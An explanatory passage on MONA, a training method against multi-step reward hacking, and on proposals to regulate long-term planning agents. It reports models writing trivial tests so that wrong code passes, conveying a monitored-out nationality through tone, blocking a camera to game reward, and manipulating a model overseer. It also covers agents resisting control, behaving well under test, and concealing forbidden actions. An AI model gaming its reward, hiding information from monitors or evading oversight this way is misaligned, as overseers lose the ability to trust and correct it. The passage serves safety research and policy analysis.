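In the programming task, a model based on Gemini 1.5 Flash earned reward for writing valid, correct tests and then for writing code that passed them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that all had the same answer. For example, if every test of a prime-number checker uses a prime, a program that always answers "yes" will pass. The model's measured reward rose, but its code did badly on separate, better tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward, but its code did better on those separate tests. The researchers ran the training ten times with each method. They had first told the model to be a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at the task to show much improvement.

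In the loan data, the applicant's nationality always predicted the right decision, while income minus expenses did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten application, but ordinary training taught the model to convey it through tone. One applicant, a teacher with about $350 a year left after expenses, received a favourable summary when the application said she was Welsh and a more critical one when it said she was English. Changing the nationality made the model's decisions much worse, which shows that it was using this information. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

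The researchers once accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so it favoured mentioning nationality. The model still hinted at nationality instead of stating it, probably because it tended not to mention nationality even before training. The penalty therefore cannot explain the hidden message here, although the comparison in Google's training run suggests that the penalty did cause the silence there.

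The grid is a box-pushing puzzle similar to Sokoban, but its reward has a flaw. Each box in the hole adds 1 point, each step subtracts 0.01, and the game ends when the camera sees a box go in. Blocking the camera therefore increases the total reward if getting the second point takes fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents that looked far enough ahead learned to block it, although nobody had specified that as a subgoal. The MONA agent pushed in one box. When the approval was less accurate, an agent had to look further ahead to do the task well, but there was still a range in which it succeeded without hacking.

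The overseer's knowledge turned out to be crucial. In another loan experiment, a fixed copy of the model made the decision, and the score of the result served as approval. The hints about nationality returned because the agent learned to write summaries that influenced the fixed copy. HalfWeg chooses which plans to learn from in much the same way, by running them in an emulator and comparing where they end. A developer who wanted the benefits of MONA could not approve landmarks this way, and would need a judgement of whether each landmark looked sensible in itself.

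Director's upper level learns from rewards far beyond the next subgoal, so it has an incentive to set up later gains, even though the level below works towards a nearby subgoal. Applying MONA here would require an overseer to approve each subgoal without seeing the result. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. By that standard, HalfWeg's landmarks 64 moves ahead are probably too distant, because people can't reliably read them.

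MONA also reduces performance. Farquhar and colleagues cite AlphaGo's "Move 37" against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake to top players until they understood it after the game. An overseer would probably not have approved it. The ant that had to visit four colours in an unfamiliar order would pose a similar problem. An overseer who knew the order could approve each subgoal, but if nobody knew the order, the agent could find it only by learning from the reward at the end.

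MONA does not prevent single-step hacks, such as writing code that lists the expected answers to its tests or flattering the user. It also does not remove harmful behavior a model learned in some other way. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the models of the time and presented it as preparation for much more capable ones. Their language-model experiments had only two steps per episode, so it is still unclear how well the method would work on tasks with hundreds of steps.

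### Restricting long-term planning agents

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and that governments should tightly control the resources needed to build them.

Cohen and colleagues start from an agent trained to maximise its reward. If people can withhold that reward, a sufficiently capable agent has an incentive to take away their control when it gets the chance. They extend the argument to other long-term planning agents, since human control could also stop these from carrying out their plans. They think tests are unlikely to reveal the danger, because an agent might recognise a test and behave well until it had a real opportunity, and a test that gave it one would be dangerous.

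The argument shows why such an agent might resist control, but not how strong the tendency would be in a particular system. Lindsey provides some evidence from large models, reporting that Claude and other AI systems have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. That makes concealment a practical problem, but hiding a forbidden action falls far short of planning to escape control, and people found out in these cases.

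A ban also needs a workable definition of a long-term planning agent. Plan length is a poor guide, as HalfWeg's long solutions show, and looking for a planning component in the design would miss DRC. A regulator could ask how far ahead training rewards an agent, but even this would miss some cases. Farquhar and colleagues point out that language models write coherent paragraphs although their training rewards them for predicting one word at a time, and a model that learns by imitation can pick up long-term strategies in the same way.

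*Position* (2025), by Osogami of IBM Research, proposes regulating agents by the sequences of actions they take autonomously instead of the computing power used to train them. Inspectors could observe these sequences more easily than planning inside a network. Any limit on their length would have to depend on what the actions can do, since a single command might delete every backup. An agent could also pursue a long plan through many short sequences if it kept notes between them.

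MONA suggests a less restrictive alternative, in which developers build capable agents but train them to follow only plans that people can judge in advance. Cohen and colleagues could reply that nobody has shown this works for the agents they worry about, and that competition would tempt developers to give up safety for better performance. That temptation is a reason for regulation even if MONA works.

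Better ways to see inside models could weaken the case for a ban, which depends heavily on the claim that tests will miss dangerous agents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found unspoken awareness of being tested in Claude Opus 4.6, and such awareness could make a behavioural test misleading. If monitors could detect it reliably, regulators would have more reason to trust a good result. But Anthropic does not yet trust its own monitors as a main defence, so a regulator could not safely rely on them to approve an agent that might have reason to deceive its testers.
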